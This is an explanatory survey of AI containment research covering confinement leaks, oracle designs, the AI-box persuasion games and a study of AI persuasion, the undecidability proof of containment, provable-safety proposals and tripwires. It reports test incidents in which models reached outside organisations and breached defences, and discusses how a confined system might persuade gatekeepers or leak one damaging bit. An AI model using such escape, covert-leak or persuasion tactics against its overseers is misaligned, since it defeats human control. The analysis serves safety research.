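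Keepers can limit the harm by deciding in advance how they will act on each possible answer, and asking a question only if they would accept all of those actions. The dam question fails this standard, but the cancer question meets it because either answer leads to a trial that the scientist was willing to run anyway. Restricting the answers, as Yampolskiy's protocol does, limits only the information they carry, so keepers have to limit harm through their choice of questions.

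Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, finds a similar gap in Lampson's original case by replacing the service and its owner with learned agents that can reason about each other. An ordinary program that leaks a few bits isn't necessarily leaking the most damaging ones. Strategic agents that share enough knowledge can each work out which fact about the customer would be most damaging to leak, without communicating about it. The channel then has to carry only the value of that fact, which may take just one bit, such as whether a person has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan.

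On this analysis, a small leak implies small harm only if at least one of three conditions holds:

1. The sender is not strategic.
2. The sender and the receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a damaging fact.
3. The channel carries less information than the most damaging fact contains.

Ordinary narrowing often meets the last condition when the harm is spread over many bits, as when the secret is a long document, but it fails when the harm depends on a single yes or no.

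Game theorists and researchers on information flow already knew that small signals can have large effects, and Schroeder de Witt does not claim the discovery. He concludes that designers may need to limit the harm a system can do even where they cannot guarantee confinement. His note is theoretical, and its agents have a partner outside, while Yampolskiy's confined AI may have none. The advice still applies, because a keeper who acts on the AI's answer can do the same damage without being an accomplice. Schroeder de Witt's point about shared knowledge also weakens the case for erasing a system's memory. Copies of one system that each answer a single question, with no record of the others, may still make compatible choices because they reason alike.

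### Oracles and the price of usefulness

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the oracle, an AI that answers questions but leaves every decision about how to use the answers to people. This is a compromise between sealing an AI off and letting it act freely. They reviewed various methods of controlling an oracle, found considerable difficulties, and concluded that it might be safer than unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

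Perfect containment would make an oracle useless, as Chalmers recognised about his leakproof world. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) makes the same point by supposing that all information about the real world is classified. A machine that leaked none of it could not help with any real-world problem.

Keepers can make the system more useful by widening the channel. A choice from a list of 1,000 options carries about 10 bits, and a page of 3,000 characters can carry up to 24,000. Unlike a yes or no, a page can explain a treatment or describe a design, but it also gives the system far more ways to mislead its readers.

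The trade-off is less severe for questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. If people ask for the two prime factors of a very large number, they can check the answer by multiplying the factors. There is only one correct pair, so a system that has to answer correctly has almost no freedom to choose its message. Questions about medicine or policy rarely have this form.

An oracle that seeks a reward also has a reason to give whichever answer will lead people to increase that reward. Keepers could remove this reason by switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer, but it would then have no incentive to answer usefully either. A design called the counterfactual oracle instead leaves the answer unread only on occasions chosen at random, when an automatic process scores it against what later happens. The oracle can earn its reward only on those occasions, so it does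 best by always answering as if nobody will read the answer. The rest of the time, people read its answers and use them. The design suits predictions that can be checked against later events. It also relies on an assumption about the oracle's goals rather than its confinement, namely that it cares only about its reward for the current question.

Researchers face a similar trade-off when they test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above the human level. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy expect careful research teams to test an AGI before using it, but warn that the testing itself may be unsafe.

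A light form of containment, such as a virtual machine on an ordinary computer, can still be worth having during tests. Isolated hardware slows every experiment, so researchers will be tempted to work around it. A team is safer with a modest restriction it keeps in place than with a strict one it plans to adopt later. Light containment can also prevent accidents involving systems that are not trying to get out. This reasoning holds best for weak systems and does not extend to a system capable of attacking the container.

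*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a guide that Yampolskiy co-wrote, matches precautions to a system's potential for escape. Conventional software, at level 0, needs only standard cybersecurity. A level 1 system may stumble on unwanted ways of meeting its goal, and a level 2 system deliberately tries to hack its environment, so operators should monitor both closely. A level 3 system is an AGI able and motivated to break through most security. According to the guide, such a system cannot be confined indefinitely, but strong security could still let people get limited benefit from it while it is contained.

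### From delay to uncontrollability

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) extends his doubts about confinement to every method of control, arguing that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He reports general agreement that capability control methods, such as restricted environments and tripwires, are "at best temporary safety measures". Unlike in his earlier paper, he has little hope for what comes after them. He writes that the best people can hope for is safer AI that is never completely safe.

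He defines the control problem as the question of how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. Safety and control can conflict. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates this with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under delegated control, the car decides what is good for the passenger without waiting for an order. Between these extremes, it might pull over at the first safe place. Moving away from literal obedience may make the passenger safer, but it gives the car more control.

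Yampolskiy concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because he reasons that a method that works in this case would also work in easier ones. But even if nothing can control a self-improving superintelligence, some methods may control weaker systems, and he agrees that people can fully verify a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe. He replies that technological progress will eventually force people to face the hardest case. This is a prediction about what people will choose to build, which no theorem about machines can establish.

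His claims about proof are also hard to reconcile. He says nobody knows with any confidence whether the control problem is solvable, yet he claims to show that it is not. He points out that nobody has published a proof that control is possible, but the lack of such a proof does not show that control is impossible. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning against calling a problem impossible before studying it in detail, and says he seeks to prove impossibility in the strict mathematical sense. Undecidability results provide some support of that kind, but much of his case consists of arguments and evidence from other fields, which cannot establish mathematical impossibility.

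The disagreement is largely about what counts as success. Where human extinction is possible, Yampolskiy holds that "there is no such thing as partial safety". This is a defensible standard for declaring the problem solved, but a poor guide to whether a safeguard is worth having. A measure that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 1 per cent is clearly worth adopting, even though it leaves people in danger. Yampolskiy's own protocol makes sense only if partial protection is worth having, since he expected it to delay disaster rather than rule it out.

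Yampolskiy kept to his conclusion in his 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. If no permanent solution exists, researchers cannot use the delay to find one, but people could still use it to learn from weaker systems or to agree not to build the most capable ones.

### Tests that reached outside organisations

In 2021, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* reported that AI systems either did not try to escape or could not break out of simulations. That assessment is now out of date. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Meta disclosed the same year that models had reached outside organisations during tests, and Google made a similar disclosure.

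Incidents like these can happen because the testers set the boundary wrongly and the system used a connection it was never supposed to have, or because the system defeated a boundary the testers had set as intended. An investigator can tell which by checking whether the testers' controls, working exactly as configured, would have allowed the contact.

Anthropic's disclosures about its incidents suggest that people set the boundaries wrongly. The models got past defences belonging to outside organisations, but the testers were not relying on those defences to confine the models. The incidents are therefore good evidence of what such models can do once they have a connection, but weak evidence about whether a correctly configured boundary would have held. In Meta's and Google's cases, a model reached an outside organisation, which could have happened because the boundary was set wrongly or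 because the model got through it. The second explanation holds only if the intended boundary was in force at the time. The same question applies to OpenAI's agents, which broke out of an evaluation environment in 2026.

Yampolskiy's definition of an escape depends on what the authority in charge has authorised, so it is unclear whether contact made through a misconfigured test counts as one. The testers did not intend to permit the contact, but their settings allowed it. For safety, their intention is the better standard. If the settings were the standard, contact through an overlooked opening would never count as an escape, and Lampson expected such openings in any system of moderate complexity.

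Human error is not a reassuring explanation, since people will keep making mistakes and more capable systems will probably be better at finding them. But configuration errors are easier to correct than a gap in intelligence. Before putting an AI behind a boundary, testers can run a harmless program there to see whether it can reach the outside. They don't need to know the AI's goals to run this test.

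## Whether a human guard can be persuaded to release the system

A box that people can open is only as secure as their judgement. Chalmers assumed that people would control a confined system's release, and the gatekeeper is the person with that authority. Even if the walls are perfect, a dangerous system gets out whenever the gatekeeper wrongly agrees to release it. This much is hard to dispute. People disagree about how easily a system could talk a gatekeeper into it, and there are three claims here of very different strength:

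1. A system could persuade some gatekeepers.
2. A system could persuade most gatekeepers.
3. A system could defeat every arrangement of gatekeepers, however many there are and whatever rules they follow.

Human guards would be ruled out altogether only if a system could talk its way out under every arrangement. If it could persuade only some gatekeepers, its keepers could try to exclude them, but they may not know whom to exclude. The chance of at least one failure also grows with repeated conversations. If a system has a 1 per cent chance of winning release in each daily conversation, and the days are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97 per cent. The true figure would probably be lower, because a guard who has already refused a hundred times is likely to refuse again.

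### The AI-box experiment

Chalmers cites the AI-box experiment, which Yudkowsky devised in 2002 for people who said that nothing a machine could say would make them release it. One person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, and they talk privately by text for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper doesn't release the AI, the AI player pays a small sum.

The AI player may not offer or threaten anything outside the game, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but can refuse for a bad reason or no reason, and can drop out of character. Other rules favour the AI player, who decides the result of any test of the AI. The gatekeeper has sole authority over release and may not consult anyone. Neither player may reveal more than the outcome unless both agree.

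Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean in July, with $20. Both gatekeepers let him out. The players had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum, and he wrote the full rules after the second game. He later played three more games against people who had offered stakes in the thousands of dollars. They seemed to him more curious than convinced that they could hold out. He won one of these games and lost two, then stopped playing.

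That makes three releases in five games. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of safety research, says he was "often" able to convince the gatekeepers, which is fair for three in five, though a reader might imagine many more games. Both losses came at high stakes, but this is only weak evidence that real money makes gatekeepers firmer. If the stakes made no difference and the three releases fell at random among the five games, there would still be a 30% chance that both low-stakes games ended in release.

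Others have repeated the game. Justin Corwin played 26 times, with no time limit, against people he had approached himself, and won many of the games but not all. Tuxedage, a pseudonymous player, reported winning two of five games as the AI and one game as the gatekeeper. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage wrote that victories for the AI are the exception and that gatekeepers should win by default.

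The result can depend on small changes to the rules. In one game that Tuxedage lost, the players let the gatekeeper, instead of the AI player, decide the facts of the imagined world. The gatekeeper was convinced afterwards that he would have lost under the usual rules. Real gatekeepers would be between these two cases, since they can check some of a system's claims but not all.

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024) is a more recent report by a player who had thought it was impossible to lose. The two players lived together, staked no money, and had not registered the game publicly in advance. One commenter had won as gatekeeper but never written it up, and wondered whether other unsurprising gatekeeper wins also go unreported. If so, gatekeepers give in less often than the published games suggest.

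### What the games can support

Yampolskiy complained that the protocol was unscientific and explicitly designed to show that confinement is impossible. Yudkowsky largely agrees that it was unscientific, calling the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The charge of bias is only partly fair. The rules put the gatekeeper at a disadvantage by forbidding advisers and independent tests, but a human plays the AI and has only a few hours to persuade someone who earns money by refusing. A test of the claim that nothing could persuade a particular person also does not have to be balanced, because one genuine release refutes the claim.

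The secrecy is a bigger problem. Yudkowsky withheld the transcripts so that people couldn't read one and decide they would have held out, but without transcripts, outsiders can't tell why a gatekeeper gave in. No gatekeeper believed a dangerous machine was at the other end. Some may have released the AI out of curiosity, or to make other people take AI risk more seriously, and neither reason would excuse a real guard.

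Hal Finney, a reader of Yudkowsky's rules, suggested publishing an interview with the gatekeeper before the game so that outsiders could judge the gatekeeper's resolve. A commenter on the 2024 report proposed that a trusted third party read the log and answer a few set questions about the most likely innocent explanations. Third parties did read some of Tuxedage's logs and confirmed that the players had kept to the rules. Their confirmation makes fabrication less likely, but it does not explain the gatekeepers' motives.

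Taken at face value, the games show that some gatekeepers can be talked into a release, even by a human, but they are poor evidence about most gatekeepers. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and could not imagine losing, Tuxedage picked opponents by how much they would pay, and nobody knows how many games went unreported. One commenter on the 2024 report pointed to prisons, where inmates have a strong incentive to talk their guards into releasing them and, in his understanding, hardly ever succeed. Prison guards don't face superhuman persuaders, but they have training and face penalties that no gatekeeper in the games had.

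The games give no evidence for the claim about every arrangement, because the rules allow only a single gatekeeper with sole authority. Yudkowsky listed committees of gatekeepers as a possible variant and left them for others to try.

### Controlled evidence on AI persuasion

In the AI-box games, a person played the AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested real AI systems in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked by text with a randomly assigned human or AI persuader, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Conversations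 with persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes.

The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of human persuaders. The table gives the average shift in agreement for each human group, relative to the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved people.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift (percentage points) | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
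| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI average.

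In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a fundraising firm raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the lead mainly to the amount of information an AI can deliver in a conversation. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

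The effects also faded. The researchers surveyed participants from the policy experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

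Persuading someone to donate is very different from persuading a trained guard to break a rule. The participants were paid volunteers in online surveys who could lose at most a £1 bonus they had just received. A guard who releases the system without permission could lose a job or do far worse harm, and knows that the speaker is a machine that may be trying to get out. Only the persuaders were trained in these experiments, so the results don't show whether training would make a guard harder to persuade. An average shift of 13 points on a scale is also not a decision. The closest result to a decision is that, among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, against 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders.

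But a gatekeeper may not have to break any rule to release the system. If the rules permit release once the gatekeeper judges the system safe, the system only has to change that judgement, and the first three experiments measured changes of opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could use persuasion to influence the people who audit them. Their results are therefore more relevant to an auditor deciding whether to approve a system than to a guard ordered never to release it. They also make it hard to treat a human player's success in the AI-box game as the upper limit of what a machine could do by text.

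### What the remedies cost

Adding guards helps only if all or most of them must agree to release the system. Suppose that each of three guards has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a release, and that their errors are independent. If any one of them can release the system, the chance of a wrongful release is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, which is higher than with a single guard. If all three must agree, the chance is 0.1³, or one in a thousand.

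The assumption that guards decide independently is optimistic, because guards who read the same conversation see the same arguments. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the system has an argument that would convince anybody, the risk of release cannot fall below 5 per cent however many guards there are. Requiring unanimity also makes it harder to release a benign system. If each guard would rightly approve such a system 90 per cent of the time, three guards deciding independently would all approve it only about 73 per cent of the time.

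A lock that needs several keys is a stronger safeguard than a rule against acting alone. In one of Yudkowsky's untested variants, each member of a committee is able to free the AI, but they are only allowed to do so together. If the lock needed several members' keys, no member could free the AI alone. Such a lock is inconvenient, because several people have to be present whenever it must be opened, and busy staff may start lending each other their keys.

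Keepers can also forbid free conversation. Yampolskiy's restricted answers are a strict way to do this, and the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest a milder way, limiting the length and speed of replies. But these limits only reduced the AI's persuasiveness to that of coached elite debaters, who still moved opinion by almost 10 points. The limits also shortened the average reply by about four-fifths, which would be a serious loss to anyone who wanted the system to explain its work.

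Another option is to have one team converse with the system and a second team, which never sees the conversations, decide on release from test results. The second team would know less about the system, and would need to check facts independently of the first team, whom the system might already have persuaded. Such checks matter because participants in these experiments were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

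A compulsory wait between approval and release may be the easiest safeguard to add. One gatekeeper who had let Tuxedage out said later, after some thought, that he no longer stood by the decision. A system that persuades its guards only temporarily can still get out if release takes effect at once, but not if the guards must confirm their decision after a period without contact with the system. The AI-box game cannot test this, because when a gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player may declare that the week has passed. The follow-up survey doesn't show how much persuasion wears off in a week either, because it came months after the conversations. Keepers would have to guess how long to wait, and if the system was benign, people would go without its help in the meantime.

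## The proof that containment is undecidable and what it leaves open

If an AI system might persuade its guards, its keepers may prefer to use a program to decide whether to run it. The program would inspect the system's code beforehand and work out whether running it would harm people, and it could not be persuaded or rushed. In 2021 a group of computer scientists proved that no such program can be right about every system it might inspect. Their proof is short and mathematically valid, but people dispute whether it supports the paper's title, which claims that superintelligence cannot be contained.

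### The halting problem

Some programs finish, or halt, and others run forever. A program that adds two numbers and prints the result will halt, but it can be much harder to tell with other programs. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. A program that checks these numbers in turn and stops at the first exception will halt only if the conjecture is false, and nobody knows whether it is. Running the program may never settle the question, because a program that has run for a year could still halt the next day.

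The halting problem is to find a single procedure that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program will halt on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. If one did, a programmer could write a program called Contrary that reads the code of any program and uses the procedure to determine whether that program would halt when given its own code. Contrary then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is yes and halting if it is no. When Contrary is given its own code, it does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the procedure is wrong about Contrary and cannot be correct for every program.

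A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no procedure a computer could carry out answers every instance correctly, so a cleverer checker would not help. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* argues that, under the known laws of physics, the same limit applies to every physical device, so even a superintelligence could not solve the halting problem.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this result to safety. They imagine a procedure called Harm, which takes a program and its input and determines whether running the program would harm humans. A second procedure, Control, blocks the program if Harm answers yes and lets it run if Harm answers no. The proof that Harm cannot exist goes as follows:

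1. Suppose that Harm answers correctly for every program and every input.
2. Take any program T and any input I, without knowing whether T halts on I.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something that harms people.
4. Running T is only calculation and hurts nobody, so HaltHarm harms people if T halts and harms nobody if T runs forever.
5. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T halts.
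6. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that somebody has written a precise definition of harm, but their proof requires only that at least one finite piece of code counts as harmful and that calculation in isolation does not. Replacing "harms humans" with "prints the letter Q" gives a proof, by the same steps, that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print a Q. So far, the theorem is about the difficulty of predicting arbitrary programs rather than about danger in particular.

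Alfonseca and colleagues further assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any other program, that its input is the state of the world, which might contain any such program, and that its programming language includes at least one instruction that harms humans. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable for such a machine.

They also hold that strict containment would require simulating the machine, which they called infeasible in their first version (2016) and impossible in the published one. The proof doesn't depend on this claim, since it also rules out a checker that reasons about the code without running it.

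### Recognising a superintelligence

The paper's second result is that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. It rests on Rice's theorem of 1953, which concerns properties of what a program outputs for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can tell for every program whether it has the property. This is true even of simple properties, such as accepting exactly one password. Alfonseca and colleagues treat superintelligence as another such property.

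*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* disputes this. Rice's theorem does not cover properties that depend on how a program reaches its outputs, and intelligence seems to depend partly on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have thought it less intelligent, even if the answers had been the same. The paper makes a similar point about containment. Two programs can give identical outputs even if one briefly writes a secret into memory, where an observer could read it, and then erases it. If containment must also rule out such leaks, Rice's theorem does not settle whether it is decidable, though the paper's author still expects that it is not. He accepts that containment is undecidable as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, so his objection weakens their claim about intelligence more than their theorem about harm.

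A superintelligence is unlikely to arrive unnoticed merely because no procedure recognises every possible one. People could see that a particular chess program was beating the world's best players without a test that works on all programs. A machine that hid its abilities would be harder to recognise, but Rice's theorem has no bearing on that kind of deception.

### From "no general procedure" to "cannot be contained"

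Many readers have taken the theorem to rule out control altogether. The Max Planck Society, in *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, announced that the researchers had shown it would be "fundamentally impossible to control" a superintelligent AI. Haider argues that the halting problem and other theoretical limits together prove containment impossible. Yampolskiy also draws on undecidability in his wider argument against the possibility of control.

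Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) objected within two months of publication. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, while engineers want to know about particular programs. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

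Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver problem to show how hard prediction is, but it also shows that an undecidable problem can be solved in particular cases. A busy beaver is a simple program that starts with a blank tape, writes as many symbols as any program of its size can, and then halts. No procedure identifies busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared, the best known program with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and no one had been able to prove that about 40 others of that size never halt. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining cases with a machine-checked proof. This solved the problem completely for five-state programs, but it took decades, and those programs are far smaller than any useful AI.

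Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection about particular programs, so they assume that a superintelligence can run any program. Checking such a machine for all possible inputs is as hard as checking every program. CSER replies that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing what to calculate.

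Being able to run any calculation is also different from being able to act on the result. Suppose a program runs any calculation it is given and then shows one number on a screen. Nobody could predict the number for every input, but anyone who read the code could see that the program never opens a valve. The number might still mislead someone who relied on it, so the keepers would have the familiar problem of an authorised channel, but they would not have to solve the halting problem first.

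In the proof, harm is a single recognisable step, so a guard could contain HaltHarm without predicting anything, by letting it run and refusing that step if it ever came. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose a similar filter in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. A judging function examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The filter works for any model that always finishes, but only if the judging function is correct, and Melo and colleagues consider defining that function the main practical difficulty. Real harm is harder to recognise than the step in the proof, because the same command could pay a bill or empty an account, and a flaw in a bridge design may go unnoticed until the bridge collapses.

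Iyad Rahwan, a co-author of the 2021 paper, gives a different reason for thinking a containment algorithm unusable. He says in the Max Planck Society's announcement that the algorithm might stop working, so that people would not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. But Control allows a program to run only after Harm has returned "no". If the check never ends, the program never starts, so people cannot use it and it cannot hurt them.

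### Finite machines and machines that rewrite themselves

The halting problem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, but real computers have finite memory. A computer with M bits of memory has at most 2ᴹ possible states. If it runs without outside input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever, so within 2ᴹ steps it must either halt or begin to repeat. A checker could in principle run it for that long to see which happens, but this is impractical because even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

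Melo and colleagues therefore want designers to build systems that must stop within a manageable number of steps. A single pass through an ordinary neural network already takes a fixed amount of computation, so it always stops. Running a language model in a loop, as an agent, removes that guarantee, but a counter that ends the loop restores it. It is then decidable whether the system does a specified forbidden thing during its run, though checking may still take too much computation. The system could still do harm before the counter runs out.

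The preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that restricting the problem to finite systems does not make a universal guarantee possible. It relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, which implies that no procedure can certify every statement that is true of all finite structures, even though a checker can examine any single structure. It concludes that no verifier can be infallible, complete and tractable at once.

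He then considers systems that rewrite their own code. Even if such a system is known to be safe now, no algorithm can determine in general whether it will still be safe after its next rewrite. He infers that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate of safety. That holds if the certificate has to cover any rewrite the system might produce. Keepers could instead use a fixed checker, outside the system's control, that installs a new version only if it comes with a proof of safety. If the original version was safe, every later one would be too, however much the system changed. The checker would also reject some harmless rewrites. Gumbau Mezquita regards restrictions of this kind as a sacrifice of generality, but his theorem doesn't rule them out.

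### The cautious guard

A guard can always refuse whatever it cannot prove safe, but Alfonseca and colleagues define containment in a way that excludes this strategy. They call a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". The impossibility depends on combining these two requirements, since a guard that refuses everything would meet the first.

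Suppose 100 programs await approval. The guard has proofs that 60 are safe. Another 30 are safe, but nobody has proved it, and 10 are harmful. If the guard runs only the 60, it runs no harmful programs but loses 30 useful ones, a third of all the safe programs. If it instead runs everything it cannot prove harmful, and it has no proofs of harm, it runs all 100, including the 10 harmful ones.

The theorem implies that any guard that always reaches a decision and never admits a harmful program must refuse infinitely many safe ones. If it refused only finitely many, someone could add those to a list of exceptions, and the guard would then be right about every program, which the theorem rules out. But the theorem does not determine how common these refused programs are among the programs people want to run.

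Between these extremes, keepers can accept some risk of error. Alfonseca and colleagues say that in the best case people will have to live with an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. A test might pass 28 of the 30 unproved safe programs but also one of the 10 harmful ones. Keepers who used it would gain 28 programs and admit one they should have stopped. That trade is good if the worst the harmful program can do is crash a spreadsheet, but terrible if it could kill millions of people. People run billions of unproved programs on their phones because a mistake usually does little harm.

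It also matters which programs are in the refused group. Melo and colleagues point out that designers can combine components already proved safe in ways that preserve safety, which gives them infinitely many proved systems. Programs written with a proof in mind should therefore rarely be among the 30. However, the most capable current systems are produced by training, which doesn't design them to be easy to prove things about. Alfonseca and colleagues add that formal verification, the mathematical checking of programs, works only for highly restricted classes of programs, such as those for scheduling trains. A superintelligence would need much broader access to the world to help with epidemics or climate change. If they are right, the 60 might be only simple programs such as timetables and calculators, with everything people wanted a superintelligence for among the 30. This is a more serious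 objection to the cautious guard than undecidability is, but it is a forecast about engineering, and better methods of proof could overturn it.

### Proofs for particular systems

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building a society's whole technical infrastructure on something like the cautious guard. Its central tool is proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a written specification. Computers would run nothing else, and devices such as drones and DNA synthesisers would act only after checking that the action complied with their rules. An untrusted AI could write both the code and the proof, because the checker would reject a wrong proof whoever wrote it. People would have to keep control of the specification and the checker.

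The plan relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. One checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, is only about 300 lines long. But the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. If each step of a 40-step proof offers two choices, there are about 1.1 trillion candidates. If a prover can split the task into two independent 20-step proofs, it has only about 2.1 million to search. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to become good at finding proofs, and cite systems that proved 56.5 per cent of Metamath's theorems in 2020 and 82.6 per cent in 2022. Proving theorems from a library is far from proving that a complex program is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that people needed an enormous effort to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

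Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect most of the finished programs to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, which other tools would extract and rewrite as ordinary code. The extraction would rely on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its results. This may be the weakest part of the plan, because if a network's ability consists of millions of small regularities, there may be no compact algorithm to extract. An AI might explain its own knowledge in code, but they concede that this could require human-level general intelligence, and so come too late to make the first systems at that level safe.

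They also argue that only proof can guarantee safety. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated, and a powerful enough adversary may find out how. The argument is valid for a fixed finite machine, since an exhaustive check of its states would itself be a proof. But that proof could be too long for anyone to write down, so failing to find one is poor evidence of a flaw. If there is a flaw, an adversary with the same physical limits might never find it either.

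*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches with the same aim. Each has a world model that describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces the guarantee. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The AI can remain a black box as long as the verifier can establish that its outputs satisfy the specification. For a self-driving car, the specification might be a set of driving rules, and the world model would cover roads, weather and other drivers. The car would also monitor whether the model's assumptions still held, and switch to a simpler backup system if they didn't.

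### Proofs about a model of the world

A proof of this kind shows only that the system is safe if the world behaves like the model. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. Tegmark and Omohundro respond by asking for formal models of the hardware and the attacker's abilities too. That extends the guarantee, but somebody still has to check the new models against real devices, which a proof cannot do.

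Small errors in a model add up. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the system will really meet its specification. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 37 per cent after a thousand steps. Raising it to 99 per cent would require an error rate of about one in 100,000.

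They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is fair, provided that people who hear the word "guaranteed" remember the assumptions behind it. They also argue that an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity only if sufficiently accurate models of the world were possible. But the accurate model might exist only inside the dangerous AI, in a form people cannot inspect.

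Specifying what counts as harm is similarly difficult. Engineers can list the pathogens a DNA synthesiser must not produce, but nobody has a comparably precise definition of harmful advice. Designers can use a measurable substitute for harm, but a system that optimises hard against the substitute may satisfy it and still do harm. They can also write a conservative specification that guarantees safety but rules out some safe behaviour, just as the cautious guard refuses some safe programs.

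Human beings are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, and observe that such a model would amount to an AGI. They suggest that the verifier could instead consider a set of ways people might behave and require the system to be safe under all of them. This works well for a car avoiding pedestrians who may step in any direction. For a system that talks to its gatekeeper, the set would have to include every way the gatekeeper might react to an argument, including agreeing to release the system. The verifier could then approve hardly any conversations unless something other than the gatekeeper's judgement kept the system confined.

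## Tripwires that shut a system down

For most advanced AI systems, nobody can prove they are safe before running them, so operators also need a way to stop them while they run. A tripwire shuts a system down automatically, without anyone having to predict everything the system might do.

### The parts of a tripwire

A tripwire uses a detector to check for a sign that its designers take as evidence of danger. When the evidence is strong enough to reach a set threshold, the tripwire triggers a response.

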